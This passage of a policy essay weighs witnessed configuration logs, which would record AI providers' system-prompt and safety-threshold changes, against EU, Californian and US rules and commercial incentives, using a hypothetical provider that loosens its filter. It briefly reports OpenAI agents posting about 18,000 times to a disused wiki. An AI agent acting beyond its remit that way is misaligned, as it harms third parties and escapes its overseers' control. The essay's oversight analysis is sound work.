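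The log would also have to include the marketplace's own changes, because the marketplace controls part of the configuration. Abraham and Bucknall report that Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. Retirement dates can differ too. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. Some hosts may not welcome scrutiny. Together AI's terms, for example, prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

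Government buyers can ask for more than most customers. A 2025 US executive order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and to be transparent about ideological judgments. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. Chan reports that under guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, agencies may, for example, ask vendors to disclose actions that affect how factual a model's answers are.

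An agency could probably use this to ask for Lindholt's prompt, and perhaps for notice when it changes. But the prompt Lindholt discloses when it signs the contract may not be the one it uses three months later. The order and the guidance also cover only truthfulness and neutrality, as Chan points out, so a looser filter for questions about toxic gas would fall outside them. Chan expects developers to redact less in documents for government clients than in public ones, so an agency might receive something like an escrowed log.

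An insurer could offer a lower premium in return for a log. If a chatbot run by Lindholt harmed someone, Lindholt's insurer would want to know whether the responsible change happened during the policy period, and a dated entry could settle that. However, the insurer would need records of many past losses to know how much a log reduces the risk, and few such records exist for AI services. Chan lists the relation between this kind of evidence and insurance as an open research question.

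### What the law requires about changes

None of the rules described here requires an append-only record, and none clearly requires a provider to tell the public when it edits a system prompt or changes a safety threshold.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating changes to models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. In the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to "drawing up and keeping up-to-date model documentation". According to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, they must also keep this documentation as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alterations. These are ordinary record-keeping requirements, whereas a log with witnesses also exposes intended alterations, including those made by the company itself.

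Under the code, a company that builds a product on a provider's model can request further information and should normally receive it within 14 days, according to Freshfields. This would help with a lasting change, but a ten-hour prompt edit would be long over by then, and the company would have to suspect something before it asked.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers the most capable models and states that it applies to providers of "models with systemic risk and not AI systems". It does expect providers to take some account of the system around a model when they assess the model's risks. Chan adds that providers must give the EU's AI Office their model specs, which describe how a model should behave. But a provider could edit its prompt without changing the spec.

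Abraham and Bucknall note that the Commission's guidelines offer a computation-based threshold for substantial modifications, which mainly concerns further training. Lindholt's move from 0.70 to 0.85 involved no training, so such a threshold would not cover it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers, and the Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties are much heavier than a lost contract, but the Commission has to choose and investigate each case, whereas a browser checks every connection. The Commission could request a provider's full history of configuration changes, and a witnessed log would let it verify that the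 provider hadn't rewritten that history after receiving the request.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts to a disused German-language wiki. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the posts fit neither category cleanly. OpenAI said on September 5 that it would publish its own framework for reporting unexpected behaviour. That framework would presumably cover what a system did, so a change that nobody has yet connected to any harm would be even harder to fit into it.

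California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. As with the EU's rules, the requirement refers to the model, and the developer is the first to judge whether a modification is substantial.

SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, 2026, requires something like a receipt for AI-made images, video and audio. Where technically feasible, they must carry a hidden label that identifies the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier (National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026)). Providers must also offer a free public tool for checking content. The label doesn't cover text, so Lindholt's answers about cleaning products would carry none. It is meant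 to show that a machine made the content, and it may not reveal a prompt change, because the version name can stay the same. Still, a legislature was willing to require providers to attach a version to individual outputs.

SB 1119, also from September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Each audit describes the chatbot only at the time of testing. If the operator kept a log, the auditor could name the configuration she tested, and parents could see whether the operator later replaced it. A legal duty to keep a log may be easiest to introduce here, because the law already requires the audit and the log would only show how long it stays valid.

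A Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026 protects employees of large frontier-model developers (National Law Review's *Data Privacy and AI Regulatory Quick Clicks*). Depending on which employee reports it covers, the law could help expose omissions from a log, since an employee may know about a change that no outside test can detect.

US federal policy takes the opposite approach. Mondaq contrasts California's laws with a late September 2026 meeting in Washington, where President Trump and leading AI executives favoured self-regulation over government oversight. The companies signed a voluntary accord there. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Under the accord, an auditor could ask for a configuration log, but a company could refuse without legal penalty.

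Stricter rules would have precedents in aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices. Abraham and Bucknall note that companies in these industries already have to disclose certain changes and retest their products. They claim only that industries with fast-changing technology can operate under such requirements, not that AI carries the same risks.

### Why consumer law might discourage a log

Consumer-protection law mostly punishes companies for misleading people. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. If Lindholt promised a complete log and left out entry 7, a regulator could compare the signed promise with the gap in the log and possibly with test results. It would have a much stronger case than against a provider that had promised nothing.

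The law therefore gives Lindholt a reason not to start a log. Anthropic, for example, broke no promise when it left the hidden marker out of Claude Code's release notes. Not disclosing a change can also be deceptive, but a regulator would have to show that customers reasonably expected to be told about it and that it mattered to them.

A legislature could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every provider to state publicly whether it keeps a log and what the log leaves out. It could also treat an honest mistake that a provider quickly corrects more leniently than an omission that outsiders discover. Without that leniency, the most careful lawyers would advise providers to log only what the law requires.

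### Would a provider choose to keep one?

The best commercial argument for a log is that it can clear a provider of false accusations. It could have supported Anthropic's denial that it had deliberately degraded Claude in August 2025, and xAI's account of when someone changed Grok's prompt that May.

In the other three episodes between April 2025 and July 2026, the log would have mainly helped the critics, by confirming changes that the companies had made on purpose. A provider can't know which kind of episode it will face next, but it knows whether it tends to make changes that it would rather not explain. The most honest providers therefore have the most to gain from a log. If they adopted one, customers might start to ask why the others hadn't.

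Chan thinks that this kind of competition is possible, and that Anthropic's publication of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, probably motivated other companies to publish similar documents. Publishing system prompts is closer to keeping a configuration log, but the example is less encouraging. Of the seven other companies that the Future of Life Institute checked, only xAI had followed Anthropic in publishing them, and it started after the unauthorised edit to Grok had embarrassed it.

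A log might also make audits cheaper, because the auditor wouldn't have to reconstruct which prompt and threshold were in force on a given day. Nobody appears to have measured the saving. Certificate authorities still have yearly audits despite public logs, so a provider's log probably wouldn't replace its auditors.

Legal exposure is the most serious argument against a log. Suppose a user follows a dangerous answer from Lindholt's chatbot on June 20. Her lawyer could open the log and find that the company loosened its filter four days earlier without waiting for outside advice. In a lawsuit, Lindholt would probably have to hand over its internal records anyway, so the log would add little to what the court sees. But it would help the lawyer decide whether to sue, and it would help journalists and other injured users connect the harm to the filter change.

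Chan also warns that information about safeguards, such as a list of the metrics a company monitors, can help attackers. Salted hashes and delayed opening deal with much of this problem for prompts and thresholds. But they also weaken the log as a defence, because a provider can't use an entry to show that a change was harmless until it reveals the change.

The lack of any reward may matter more than either risk. Running the log would cost little, but connecting every prompt editor, classifier and router to it could take a large company months. Customers who don't know what a configuration log is won't pay extra for one, and the first provider to keep one gives its critics information that its competitors keep private. Certificate authorities were in much the same position in 2013. They had more than a year's notice of Chrome's first rule, but most waited until a month before it took effect.
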